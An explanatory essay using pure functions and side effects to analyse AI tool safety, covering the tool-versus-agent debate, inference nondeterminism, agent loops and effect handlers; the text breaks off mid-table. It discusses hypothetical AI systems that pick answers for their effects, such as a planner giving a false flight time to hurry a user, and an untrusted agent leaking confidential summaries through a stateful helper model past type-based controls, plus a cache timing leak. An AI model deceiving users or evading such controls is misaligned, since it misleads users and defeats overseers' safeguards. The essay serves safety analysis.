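# Pure functions and side effects as a model of AI tool safety

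## Pure functions, side effects and the idea of a safe AI tool

In computer programming, a pure function always returns the same value for the same arguments and changes nothing outside itself. Addition is the standard example, since adding 3 and 7 always returns 10 and leaves the rest of the computer as it was. A side effect is anything observable that a computation does besides returning its value, such as writing a file, sending a message or changing a stored number that other code reads. Programmers like pure functions because they are easy to test and rarely cause surprises.

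People who work on AI safety draw a similar line between systems that answer questions, leaving any action to someone else, and systems that send email, place orders or change code. Systems that only answer seem safer, and purity may explain why, since a computation that changes nothing can hardly hurt anyone. Language models seem at first to fit the description of a pure function. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes them as finite objects with fixed weights, which developers couple to computers through harnesses, the ordinary software that gives a model its input and carries out the actions specified in its output. Whether purity explains the safety of a system that only answers depends on what "changes nothing" includes, and programmers and AI researchers have meant different things by it.

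### The two conditions

The definition joins two conditions, and a function can meet either one without the other.

A function that reads a random number from a device measuring electrical noise takes no arguments and returns a different number at each call, but it writes nothing and doesn't change how any other part of the program behaves. A function that returns 7 every time and also adds a line to a log file has repeatable output, but each call changes the file.

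*Effect-driven interpretation* (Bumford and Charlow, 2025), a book that applies programming theory to the meaning of sentences, compares two functions. The first, `plus`, returns the sum of two numbers. The second, `showplus`, returns the same sum and also prints a few words on the screen. Five times the sum of 3 and 7 is 50 with either function, so someone who saw only the returned values could not tell them apart.

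A little notation makes the conditions exact. Let $a$ stand for the arguments of a function and $s$ for the state of everything outside it: files, screens, other programs' memory. Running any function then yields a value and a new state, $f(a, s) = (v, s')$. The function is pure when the value depends on the arguments alone and the state comes out as it went in:

$$f(a, s) = (g(a),\, s)$$

The noise reader violates the left part of this condition because its value depends on $s$, and the logger violates the right part because $s'$ contains one more line than $s$.

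*Type, Ability, and Effect Systems* (2025) notes that purity has no universally agreed definition and proposes three intuitions as equivalent: pure code supports mathematical reasoning; it behaves as a mathematical function of its variables; and it finishes, gives a fixed result and has no effects. The requirement to finish rules out a function that loops forever, which is useless even though it changes nothing.

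Whether a function is pure depends on which effects count as observable, and in everyday programming few do. Suppose a function stores answers it has already worked out so that it can look them up later. Each new answer changes the computer's memory. But *Formalization and Implementation of Safe Destination Passing in Pure Functional Programming Settings* (2026) counts changes to memory or environment as side effects only if a user can observe them, so by that definition a store that no other code can see doesn't make the function impure. Programmers usually also ignore the time a call takes and the electricity it uses.

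### Replacing a call with its value

Pure functions have referential transparency, which means a programmer can replace any call with its result without changing the program's behavior. In `5 * plus(3, 7)`, the program still computes 50 if the call is replaced with 10. If a call to `showplus` is replaced the same way, the program still computes 50 but no longer prints the words, so its behavior has changed.

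The term "referential transparency" comes from philosophy. W. V. Quine used it for positions in a sentence where one name can replace another for the same thing. "She lives in London" stays true if "the capital of the United Kingdom" replaces "London", but "'London' contains six letters" becomes false. Christopher Strachey applied the idea to programming languages in 1967 lecture notes.

A programmer can test a pure function by supplying arguments and checking the value it returns, without setting up a mail server or knowing what other code ran earlier. A pure call is also safe to repeat, for example after a crash, whereas repeating a call that charges a credit card charges it twice. The program can cache the value and look it up later instead of computing it again. If nothing uses the value, the programmer can remove the call.

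These gains depend on different parts of the definition. A call whose result is never used can be dropped as long as it has no side effects and would have finished, even if it returns a random number. Caching also requires the call to return the same result for the same input, because a cached noise reader would keep returning its first reading. A cached logger would still return 7 correctly, but it would stop logging.

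A pure function can still return a wrong value. One that calculates the dose of a medicine can return a lethal dose, and it will return the same dose each time for the same inputs, so a tester can reproduce the error.

A program that only computed values would also be useless, since nobody would see the results. Pure functional programming languages forbid side effects in the code that programmers write, but their programs can still produce output. *Formalization and Implementation of Safe Destination Passing in Pure Functional Programming Settings* explains that the code can return a value that represents the intention to print something, and the language's runtime, the software that executes the program, turns that value into actual printing. A pure function can thus return a complete description of an action before the runtime carries it out.

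### Side effects and harm

In AI safety, "side effect" usually means unwanted damage that a system does while pursuing a goal, which is closer to the term's sense in medicine than to its sense in programming. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) use it this way in a published exchange about the dangers of advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, argued that before people let a powerful AI do anything, they must be sure it has no detrimental side effects. He compared the danger to the way humans have killed a number of species as a side effect of their own activity.

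An action can be a side effect in the programming sense but not in the safety sense. Suppose a user asks an assistant to tell a colleague by email that a meeting has moved, and the assistant sends exactly that message. To a programmer, sending it is a side effect because a message left the machine, and returning a value can't replace sending it. In the safety sense, it isn't a side effect because sending the email was the goal. If the assistant had also copied the whole company, that would have been a side effect in both senses.

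A program can also contribute to harm without having side effects in the programming sense. The forum post *Thinking of tool AIs* counts echo chambers among the negative side effects of YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which suggests videos similar to those a viewer has already watched and so narrows the viewer's range. But the ranking calculation can take in a viewing history and return a list without writing data anywhere. The echo chamber forms later, as people watch the videos on the list.

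Writers on AI agents sometimes need both senses of "side effect" at once. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose that agents express their actions as code in a language that tracks effects. In their abstract, they list "unintended side effects" among the dangers, using the safety sense, and say that parts of a computation can be "side-effect-free", using the programming sense. Labels for AI tools separate the two senses more clearly. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive, though the specification treats these marks as advisory. A tool that sends email is not read-only, but a wanted email destroys nothing. Using the word "harm" for the safety sense avoids the confusion.

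### Karnofsky's tool and agent

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known attempt to base AI safety on the difference between answering and acting. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the risk of a future AI far more intelligent than people. He objected that it had neglected a distinction between tools and agents.

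As he described them, both kinds of system first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a set of data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarizes the calculation for its user, including what A is, the intermediate outcomes it would likely cause, and which other actions would also produce high values of P.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another, or ignore the suggestion. He argued that such a program has no overall goal that tricking the user would serve. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong route first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate manipulation. He thought that nearly all modern software keeps calculation separate from execution, and that a highly intelligent AI could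 be built the same way. He also distinguished tools from oracles, which are AI systems restricted to answering questions, because he thought the institute imagined an oracle as an agent locked in a box.

He had already sketched the program in his exchange with Tallinn. It loops over every possible action, predicts each outcome from fixed data, scores that outcome against what the user wants, and remembers the best action so far. The last line reports that action to the user. Fixing the data matters because collecting more would itself be a way of acting. Karnofsky thought the tool might start with a predetermined set of simple, safe steps for gathering data. Beyond that, it could recommend collecting more and leave the decision to people. Over time, its developers could give it more autonomy in collecting data, for instance by letting it skip particular steps of human review once those steps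 had proved to work as intended.

With its data fixed, the program comes very close to a pure function. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about the proposal, one commenter imagined a tool that comes even closer. It takes a finite list of options with their values and returns the number of the highest-valued option. The same list always gives the same number, and the user decides what to do with it. Karnofsky's own version is slightly less pure, because reporting a result on a screen is a side effect, just as it is for `showplus`. Data collection aside, his tool does a pure calculation and has one permitted effect at the end, showing the answer to a person. This effect matters mainly because most of the difficulties involve that person.

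Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, disagreed with the proposal. According to the summary on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, he described several ways in which a tool would be as hard to specify and make safe as an agent. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few AI experts seemed worried. He had since concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. This change in his view of the experts doesn't settle whether a tool is safer than an agent.

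### The argument from purity

Karnofsky claimed that tools would be far safer than agents, which is a comparison. The idea of a pure function suggests something bolder:

1. A tool only maps inputs to outputs.
2. Such a mapping changes nothing outside itself.
3. Whatever changes nothing can do no harm.
4. So the tool itself can do no harm.

The essayist Gwern Branwen sets out a version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* to reject it. In this version, people treat an AI purely as a mathematical function from data to an output such as a probability. For example, a model might learn from chemical structures which ones make useful drugs and then classify new ones, while doctors run the trials and decide what to give patients. According to the argument, a model that cannot take any action cannot do anything that people do not approve of.

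Putting a person between a program's calculation and any action prevents a whole class of disasters. *Tools versus agents* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, a critic of the tool idea, gives the example of a plan that consists of killing people one after another. An agent could start on it at once, but a tool would need people to carry it out, and they would presumably stop after the first murder or two. Having a person in between also prevents more ordinary accidents, such as a program misreading an instruction and deleting the wrong files before anyone has looked.

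The argument is also valid, so any problem must lie in its premises or in how much its conclusion establishes. The premise that a tool only maps inputs to outputs is true of every program, if the program is described in the right way. A commenter in the thread on Karnofsky's objection pointed out that programmers can rewrite any computation as a pure function. In the notation above, even a program for sending email becomes a pure function from one state of the world to another if it takes the whole state $s$ as an argument and returns $s'$ as part of its value. The email is sent only if something takes the returned state and makes it real. Calling an AI a function therefore settles little about its safety, and one has to look at what happens to its output.

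A mathematical function changes nothing, but running one on a computer is a physical process. Tallinn worried in 2011 that a very powerful system, asked a very hard question, might convert the planet into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, to work out the answer. Karnofsky replied that he had in mind a program that puts data through the hardware it already has. He seems right on that point, because a program with no means of acquiring hardware cannot acquire any, and a program that has found such means was never just mapping inputs to outputs. But his reply depends on how the system was built and confined, and calling it a "function" does not guarantee either.

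The word "itself" limits the conclusion to direct effects, which are changes made by running the system. Where the argument works, it rules out harm through direct effects but not through downstream effects, which are changes made by a person or program acting on the output. Tallinn's example was a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks a harmless predictor which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. The predictor still only answers questions, but the two programs together would be catastrophic. Karnofsky thought people would have little reason to connect programs this way. His example was Google Maps, which does not drive a car unless someone connects the car to it, and he called that neither easy nor tempting. His judgment has held up poorly now that developers routinely connect language models to software that carries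 out the models' requests.

Karnofsky did not believe the bold version. He agreed with Tallinn that a strong enough predictor would be "an enormously dangerous entity", because he feared what a user could do with a tool that helped them get whatever they wanted.

Gwern Branwen's main objection is that people will turn tools into agents, because agents are worth more. In high-frequency trading, for example, if a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can't make the whole process more than twice as fast, so firms have a strong reason to remove the human. He may well be right, but this is a prediction about what people will choose to build, and a perfectly safe tool could still lose to agents in the market.

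### Four meanings of "effect-free"

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several properties as one. When someone calls an AI system effect-free, or says that it only gives answers, they could mean any of the following:

- Its output is repeatable: the same input always gives the same output.
- It has no direct effects: running it changes nothing outside it.
- It has no downstream effects: nobody and nothing changes the world by acting on its output.
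- Its output is not selected for its downstream effects: neither the program nor its training favors an answer because of what giving that answer would cause.

A pure function has the first two properties by definition, but it may lack either of the others. Small changes to a route planner show that each property can fail while the other three hold, apart from one overlap. The overlap arises because an answer selected for its effects will normally have effects.

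| Route planner | Repeatable output | No direct effects | No downstream effects | Not selected for downstream effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed map; nobody reads the answer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Uses live traffic data; nobody reads the answer | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Uses a fixed map and reserves a parking space; nobody reads the answer | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Uses a fixed map; a driver follows the route | yes | yes | no | yes |
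| Uses a fixed map and picks whichever message will have the best effect on the driver | yes | yes | no | no |

Repeatability has the least to do with harm. The planner with live traffic data gives different answers on different days, but this doesn't make it more dangerous, and it is still repeatable if the traffic data counts as part of the input. Repeatability helps investigators, who can reproduce a bad answer and study it.

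When most people call a tool safe, they mean that it has no direct effects. Engineers can help ensure this by limiting what a system can reach, but it depends on the whole installation. A route calculation that has no direct effects when it runs alone gains one once someone adds the line of code that reserves the parking space.

Requiring an AI to have no downstream effects is too strict. Gwern Branwen notes that there is no point in getting driving directions if you then don't drive. He adds that the combined effect can be bad even when each answer is good. A shortcut that is fastest for any single driver can leave every driver slower once they all take it, a result known as Braess's paradox, and people in Los Angeles and elsewhere have accused navigation apps of causing this. *Thinking of tool AIs* uses Google Maps as its model of a safe tool, on the grounds that it has no known harm comparable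 to an echo chamber, leaving aside accidents caused by drivers looking at their phones. These descriptions can both be fair, because an app may send thousands of cars down a quiet street without having chosen any route in order to cause a jam.

The last of the four properties, selection, is the hardest to see from outside. A user might ask either of two programs for help getting to the airport. The first scores each route by how soon the user would arrive if they drove it, while the second scores each possible message by how soon the user would arrive after reading it. The second program could give a high score to the false message "your flight now leaves an hour earlier", because it makes people hurry and the scoring doesn't penalize falsehood. A commenter in the thread on Karnofsky's objection asked whether his prediction function was meant to compute what happens if humans carry out the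 action or what happens if the program outputs it. The pseudocode does not specify which.

Armstrong illustrated the point with the summaries that Karnofsky's tool would write. People could not judge a complicated plan directly, so they would depend on its summary, and someone would have to define what makes a summary good. If a good summary is one that people in the future will agree was good, then a plan to lobotomize everyone, summarized as a cure for everyone, could rank first, because its victims would agree to anything. YouTube's recommendations are a mild existing case, because their ranking depends heavily on expected watch time, which is an effect of the recommendation itself.

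Both airport programs can be pure functions. Each takes a question and a fixed set of data, always returns the same line of text for the same inputs, and writes to no file. A programmer checking for side effects would pass both.

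## Whether a call to a language model is a pure function

The two airport programs are pure because the example defined them that way. A call to a real language model is one request that sends text in and gets text back, and the calculation at its center is also a pure function. But the services people use run the model on shared computers alongside other customers' requests, and their operators add caches, memory and search tools. These services depart from a pure function in several ways, some of which matter more than others.

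### One call, step by step

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, stay fixed while people use it. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

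Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being picked. The software draws one token at random, appends it to the text, and repeats the step with the longer text until the answer is complete.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a small example. A customer-service model has read "refund order please" and can choose among four next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The software lays these end to end as four stretches between 0 and 1, then draws a number in that range. The number 0.70 falls in the second stretch, which starts at 0.637, so the model escalates the case. At a temperature of 0.5,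 the first stretch would reach 0.869, so the same number would make the model look up the order.

The "random" number normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an ordinary calculation that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. One can therefore write the whole call as

$$y = F(w, x, r)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the input text and settings, $r$ for the seed and $y$ for the answer. This function is pure. Two computers that start with the same three arguments compute the same scores and draw the same number, so they pick the same first token. They then begin the second step with the same text, and so on to the end. A limit on the length of the answer ensures that the function also finishes. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads GPT-2, a small early language model, twice, gives both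 copies the same seed and checks that they write the same tokens.

A caller who doesn't know the seed gets different answers to the same text, but an operator who recorded the seed can replay the call. Callers can also avoid the random draw by setting the temperature to zero. Servers then take the highest-scoring token every time, so the seed makes no difference.

### Rounding and server load

A temperature-zero call should give the same answer every time, but on most servers it doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a large model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York"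 and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

The explanation begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic:

$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.30000000000000004 + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001$$

$$0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6$$

Language models mostly use 16-bit numbers, which round more coarsely, and they add up thousands of terms to get each score. A tiny difference in a score usually has no effect, but it can change which token is chosen when two tokens are almost tied or when a random draw falls very close to the boundary between two stretches. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so the rest of the answer can diverge further.

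Rounding alone can't explain the 80 answers, because the same additions in the same order always produce the same rounding errors. When Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs the models, every result was identical. This is evidence against many engineers' explanation, that the answers vary because a GPU's many cores can finish in an unpredictable order.

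They traced the variation to server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and how it divides up the sums depends partly on the batch size. It might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 so that four cores can share the work, then use a different number of parts when the batch size changes, which changes the order of the additions.

The server as a whole can still be a pure function, with the entire batch as its argument:

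$$(y_1, \dots, y_k) = G(x_1, \dots, x_k)$$

The same batch always gives the same answers. But the first user supplies only $x_1$, and $y_1$ can change when somebody else's request changes. For that user, the other requests are part of the outside state $s$. Sending a request can also alter the rounding in other people's answers. Neither effect reveals the text of anyone's request.

These small differences can change results that matter. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that varying only the load changed a model's answer to 33 of 1,319 grade-school math problems.

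Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting the low-level routines so that the order of additions for one request never depends on other requests. For instance, a routine can always cut a long sum into pieces of 256 terms, however busy the server is. With the new routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new routines were slower, though. In a separate test, a server using them took 42 seconds to write 1,000 short answers instead of 26.

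Later work has made repeatability cheaper:

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, built on the same routines.
- According to *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a repeatable answer could force its whole batch through the slower routines and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why operators used such modes mostly for debugging and verification.
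- *CoRun* (2026) describes a server that keeps faster routines and controls the size of the jobs it gives them. It produced 15% to 324% more output than servers using the earlier approach.
- Xin and colleagues keep the fast routines too, but freeze the few batch-dependent values that determine which routine runs. Their servers took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes already built into two popular serving programs.

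All these fixes assume that the hardware and software stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can change a model's responses. The function therefore needs the hardware and software as another argument, which customers of a commercial service rarely control. Hydari and Iqbal note that some services accept a seed but offer only best-effort repeatability, because the systems behind them can change.

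Theorists sometimes assume that model calls are deterministic. In *λ_A*, a formal language for describing AI agents, Liu (2026) treats a model call as a function from text to text that is deterministic at temperature zero. On an ordinary server, model calls are not deterministic even at that setting. The error has little effect on Liu's main safety theorem, which requires the answer to be text but not the same text each time.

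### Caches that change the answer

Like load, the contents of the server's cache are a hidden argument. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, most servers reuse the intermediate results they computed for that text. This is called prefix caching, and it saves a lot of work because chat programs and agents resend the whole conversation at every step. It is meant to save time without affecting the answer, but it changes how many tokens the server processes at once. That can change the order of additions, which might change the answer.

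*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested 80 multi-step tasks at temperature zero with a fixed seed, sending one request at a time so that batching could not affect the results. With the cache off, repeated runs matched in every token and every recorded probability, in all ten configurations tested. With it on, one small model's runs differed from its uncached runs in 37.4% of the tasks. Compressing that model's weights from 16 bits to 4, as people often do to run models on their own machines, raised the figure to 82.5%.

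When the researchers restored the same cache contents before each run, the runs matched again, so the differences weren't random. The cache was an argument that the request didn't include, and earlier requests had set its value. It could also be hard to reset. One serving program's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the contents in place.

In a test on math problems, some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

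### Memory, logs and hosted tools

A bare model call retains nothing from earlier calls, so operators add features that make answers depend on more than the latest message. A chat seems continuous because the software sends the earlier messages along with each new one. Some products also save notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, so two messages that look identical to the user can reach the model with different text around them.

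With stored memory $m$, the service behaves as

$$f(x, m) = (y, m')$$

A call to a service with memory reads the memory and may change it. Liu's formal language describes such memory as a store with a limited capacity and an expiry time for each entry. The model call inside the service is still the function $F$, applied to the text the model receives. Someone who saved that text could repeat the call, and Hydari and Iqbal recommend that testers do so.

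Logging a request doesn't change the answer, like the logger in the previous section. The log may even make a call repeatable in practice, because engineers can replay a failure only if they have a record of the input, the settings and any tool results. But the log also contains whatever the user typed, so anyone who can read it gets that information without seeing the answer.

Some services run tools, such as web search, before they return an answer. With web search, the caller's program still sends and receives text, but the service visits websites in between. The answer depends on what those pages contain at the time, so fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same answer. The service also sends requests to those websites, which is a side effect. If a hosted tool can submit forms or run code, the call can have any direct effect the tool can, and the caller may not be able to tell from the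 returned text what the tool did.

| Feature | Does the answer depend on more than the weights, text and seed? | Does the call change anything else? |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | yes, on other users' requests | yes, the rounding in their answers |
| Prefix cache | often, on earlier requests | yes, the contents of the cache |
| Request log | no | yes, the log |
| Stored memory | yes, on saved notes | often, the notes |
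| Hosted web search | yes, on current web pages | yes, the traffic that websites receive |

### Purity for a particular observer

Read strictly, this table leaves almost no commercial model call pure. But programmers usually ignore effects that no one can observe, and one can make this allowance exact. Two states $s$ and $s'$ look the same to an observer, written $s \sim s'$, if nothing the observer could do from then on would turn out differently in one than in the other. A function is pure for that observer when

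$$f(a, s) = (g(a),\, s') \quad \text{with } s' \sim s$$

The only difference from the earlier definition is that the outside state may change in ways the observer can never detect.

If a server has a prefix cache and a fix like Xin and colleagues', which keeps the cache from affecting the answer, a call to it is pure for a caller who only reads the answers. But a caller who also times the replies can find evidence of earlier calls. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites earlier research in which caching made the first token of an agent's answer arrive 13% to 31% sooner, so an unusually quick reply suggests that the server has already processed the beginning of the text. If customers share a cache, someone could guess how a confidential document begins, send the guess and learn from the delay whether another customer had recently sent the same words. An engineer who can inspect the server's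 memory can see the cache directly.

Timing can reveal secrets even without a cache. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing leaks from the guarantees of their system, TACIT, which checks an agent's code before running it. They point out that code working on secret data could take longer for one value than for another, which would reveal a bit of information without any side effects that the type checker can see.

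They do allow trusted library code to keep a hidden cache of a function's results if a programmer has verified that the cache holds only the results of earlier calls and that the function is referentially transparent. A model call with a hidden random seed is not referentially transparent. If it were cached, repeated calls with the same input would keep returning the first result, as with the cached noise reader.

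Programmers sometimes want a model's first answer to a prompt to be reused every time. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) suggests storing a model's answers and reusing them wherever a program needs determinism. This makes the call repeatable by adding state, and two computers with separate stores can still return different answers for the same call.

### A pure type and an unproved assumption

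In Zhou and colleagues' own system, ELBA, whether a call to a language model counts as pure depends heavily on the choice of observer. A programmer can ask an AI for a whole number and give the request the type `Int`. In Haskell, the programming language Zhou and colleagues use, this type normally means that the code returns a number and has no side effects. When the program runs, ELBA sends the prompt to a language model, which writes a small program. ELBA checks that the generated program also has type `Int`, then runs it and returns the result. The check would reject a program that deleted files before returning its number.

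The type doesn't record the query to the model. In their proof, Zhou and colleagues count only tool calls with observable side effects, and they leave out the model's randomness because it doesn't affect the properties they want to guarantee. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep generated code away from the file system, but the company that runs the model also receives the query and can store it. If the prompt contains a password, a programmer can't tell from the type `Int` that the call will send the password off the computer. The call may not be referentially transparent either. The model may write a different program each time, so adding the results of two identical requests may not give twice the result of one.

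TACIT relies on statelessness, meaning that nothing left over from one call can influence a later one. It lets an untrusted agent ask a trusted helper model to summarize confidential documents. The types ensure that the agent can't use the helper to reach files or the network, and that each summary comes back in a wrapper the agent can't open. The agent can also ask the helper ordinary questions and read the replies.

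If the helper kept its earlier inputs, the agent could ask it to summarize a confidential contract and then ask, as an ordinary question, what the last contract contained. The reply would be plain text, and both requests would pass the type checker. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that their types don't rule this out, and they leave it to the infrastructure to keep the helper stateless. If an engineer later turned on a memory feature for the helper, the secrets could leak without any change to the code that the type checker examines.

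### What repeatability and statelessness are good for

Repeatability lets investigators reproduce a bad answer, and it helps with testing. If an engineer edits a model's instructions and the answer to a fixed test changes, the engineer can attribute the change to the edit if the system is repeatable. Outsiders can also rerun a request to check that a company used the model it claims. Repeatability can help with training too. In one Thinking Machines experiment, training collapsed partway through when the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model on them computed slightly different probabilities. Training went smoothly when the probabilities matched exactly, although a statistical correction for the mismatch also worked.

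However, a tester learns little about how often something happens by repeating the same test. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, the model denies the refund 1.9% of the time. A tester who always uses the same seed gets the same draw every time and will probably never see a denial. At temperature zero the model never denies the refund, but if the company then deploys it at a temperature of 1, about one customer in fifty will get a denial. To measure that rate, the tester has to run the model with many different seeds.

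A stateless model carries no information from one call to the next. One customer's secret can't turn up in another customer's answer, and an instruction hidden in one document can't affect how the model reads another document in a later call. But the software around the model can still carry information over by saving an answer and including it in a later request.

A repeatable, stateless model can still return a false or harmful answer, just as a pure function can return a lethal dose. For example, the model can return a command that deletes a folder of someone's work. Whether the folder is actually deleted depends on the software that receives the text.

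## How software turns a model's text into actions

A command to delete a folder is only text until software carries it out. Designers of purely functional programming languages faced the same gap between describing an action and performing it, and their solutions closely resemble the software that now runs AI agents.

### Describing an action without performing it

In Haskell, a value of type `IO Int` describes an action that may read or write something and then return a whole number. Nothing happens until the runtime performs the action. *Imperative functional programming* (Peyton Jones and Wadler, 1993) presented this approach and compared an action to a script. A Haskell program computes one script, and the runtime performs it.

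One of their examples prints "hello" twice:

```
mainIO = hello `seqIO` hello
  where hello = putsIO "hello"
```

Here `putsIO "hello"` describes printing the word, `seqIO` joins two descriptions into one, and the runtime performs `mainIO`. If a programmer replaces either `hello` in the first line with `putsIO "hello"`, the program still prints the word twice, because the value is a description of the printing. Replacing a call to `showplus` with its value, by contrast, lost the printed words. A program could also build a description of deleting a file, put it in a list and throw the list away without deleting the file.

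The next action often depends on the result of the last one. Peyton Jones and Wadler provide an operation that joins an action to a function, which takes the action's result and returns the next action. To echo a keystroke, for example, the action reads a character, and the function returns a description of printing that character.

A language can implement an action as a function that takes the state of the world $s$ and returns a result $v$ and a new state $s'$, much like $f(s) = (v, s')$. Copying the world at every step would take far too much computation. But if the language's operations never let a program keep an old state, the runtime can change the real world directly.

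Haskell had previously used "dialogues", in which a program was a function from a list of responses to a list of requests. A wrapper program performed the next request and added the response to the end of the list of responses, and the function could use that response to choose its next request. Programmers found this awkward, and a program that looked in the wrong place in the list of responses could crash or wait forever.

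### Handlers that choose what a request does

Effect handlers let a programmer decide what happens each time a program requests an operation. Plotkin and Pretnar introduced them in *Handlers of Algebraic Effects* (2009) as a generalization of exception handlers, the code that takes over when a program hits an error. The program pauses when it makes a request, and the handler receives the details along with the continuation, which is the rest of the program waiting for a result. The handler can perform the operation and pass the real result to the continuation. It can also pass on a made-up result, or drop the continuation so that the program stops there.

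The longer version of the paper, *Handling Algebraic Effects* (2013), includes examples based on the Unix operating system. One handler redirects a program's output to a file, and another discards the output and lets the program continue as if the output had been written. A third answers "y" to every question, so a user can confirm the deletion of many files without reading the prompts. All three handlers work without changing the program.

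Programmers can also stack handlers, and their order can matter. *Handlers in Action*, by Kammar, Lindley and Oury, combines a handler that stores numbers with one that logs every change. If a programmer swaps the two, the storage handler intercepts each change before it can reach the logger, so the log stays empty. A log of an AI agent's actions could fail in the same way.

*Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts* (Wang, 2025) applies handlers to scripts that call language models. The same script can call a live model or replay recorded answers in a test. Handlers that ran the calls in parallel made a puzzle-solving script about 11 times faster.

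### The agent loop

An AI agent is a model that a harness calls repeatedly, carrying out requests in between. The requests are tool calls, pieces of text in an agreed format that name a function and its arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." One round of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the transcript so far, along with descriptions of the available tools.
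2. The model returns text that contains a tool call.
3. The harness parses the text to find the function's name and arguments.
4. The harness passes the arguments to the handler for that function.
5. The handler acts and returns a result.
6. The harness adds the tool call and the result to the transcript.
7. The harness calls the model again with the longer transcript.

The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call or when the loop reaches a limit on rounds. Liu proves that a loop with such a limit always stops, provided each model call and each tool finishes.

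In an example from Meijer's *From Function Frustrations to Framework Flexibility*, a user asks for the value of 1+2, and the model returns a calculator call labeled "12345". The harness computes 3 and returns it with the same label, and the model answers 3. This exchange is very nearly a Haskell dialogue, with the harness as the wrapper program. The label prevents the old mistake of matching a response to the wrong request, but it doesn't ensure that the model uses the response. In another of Meijer's examples, the calculator returned 0 for 1+2 and the model still answered 3.

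### How a stateless function acquires a memory

Let $h_t$ be the transcript before round $t$, and $s_t$ the state of the world outside it. One round is then

$$y_t = F(w, h_t, r_t), \qquad (o_t, s_{t+1}) = H(y_t, s_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + y_t + o_t$$

where $F$ is the pure model call from the previous section, $y_t$ is the text it returns, $H$ is the handler, $o_t$ is the handler's result, and $+$ joins pieces of text. The model call changes nothing, and any direct effects come from $H$.

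Suppose a user asks for three copies of a file. A simple model might follow one rule: if the transcript contains fewer than three confirmations, request another copy, and otherwise write "done". This function would always return the same text for the same transcript. In the loop, it requests three copies and then stops, because each copy adds a confirmation to the transcript. The agent behaves as if it remembers what it has done because the transcript records it. If someone erased the confirmations, the agent would make three more copies. If someone inserted three false ones at the start, it would make none.

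Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, resends the full conversation history with every request, as Vaughan (2026) describes in *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained*. OpenAI chose this design so that customers who can't leave conversation data on its servers can still use the agent. An agent can therefore work on a task for hours using a model service that retains nothing between calls.

The files an agent changes also stay changed after the conversation ends. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent's main output is often code on the user's machine rather than its closing message. Someone who checks only that message can miss most of what the agent did.

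### One email under four handlers

Take the earlier request to tell a colleague that a meeting has moved, and suppose the model returns this tool call:

```
send_email(to="dana@example.com", body="We now meet at 3 pm.")
```

What happens next depends on the handler.

| Handler | What it does | Result it returns to the model | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | shows the draft to the user | "Draft shown, not sent" | text on a screen |
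| Simulate | adds the message to a fake outbox | "Sent" | an entry in test data |
| Ask | shows the message and waits for approval | "Sent" or "Rejected by user" | a prompt, then an email if the user approves |
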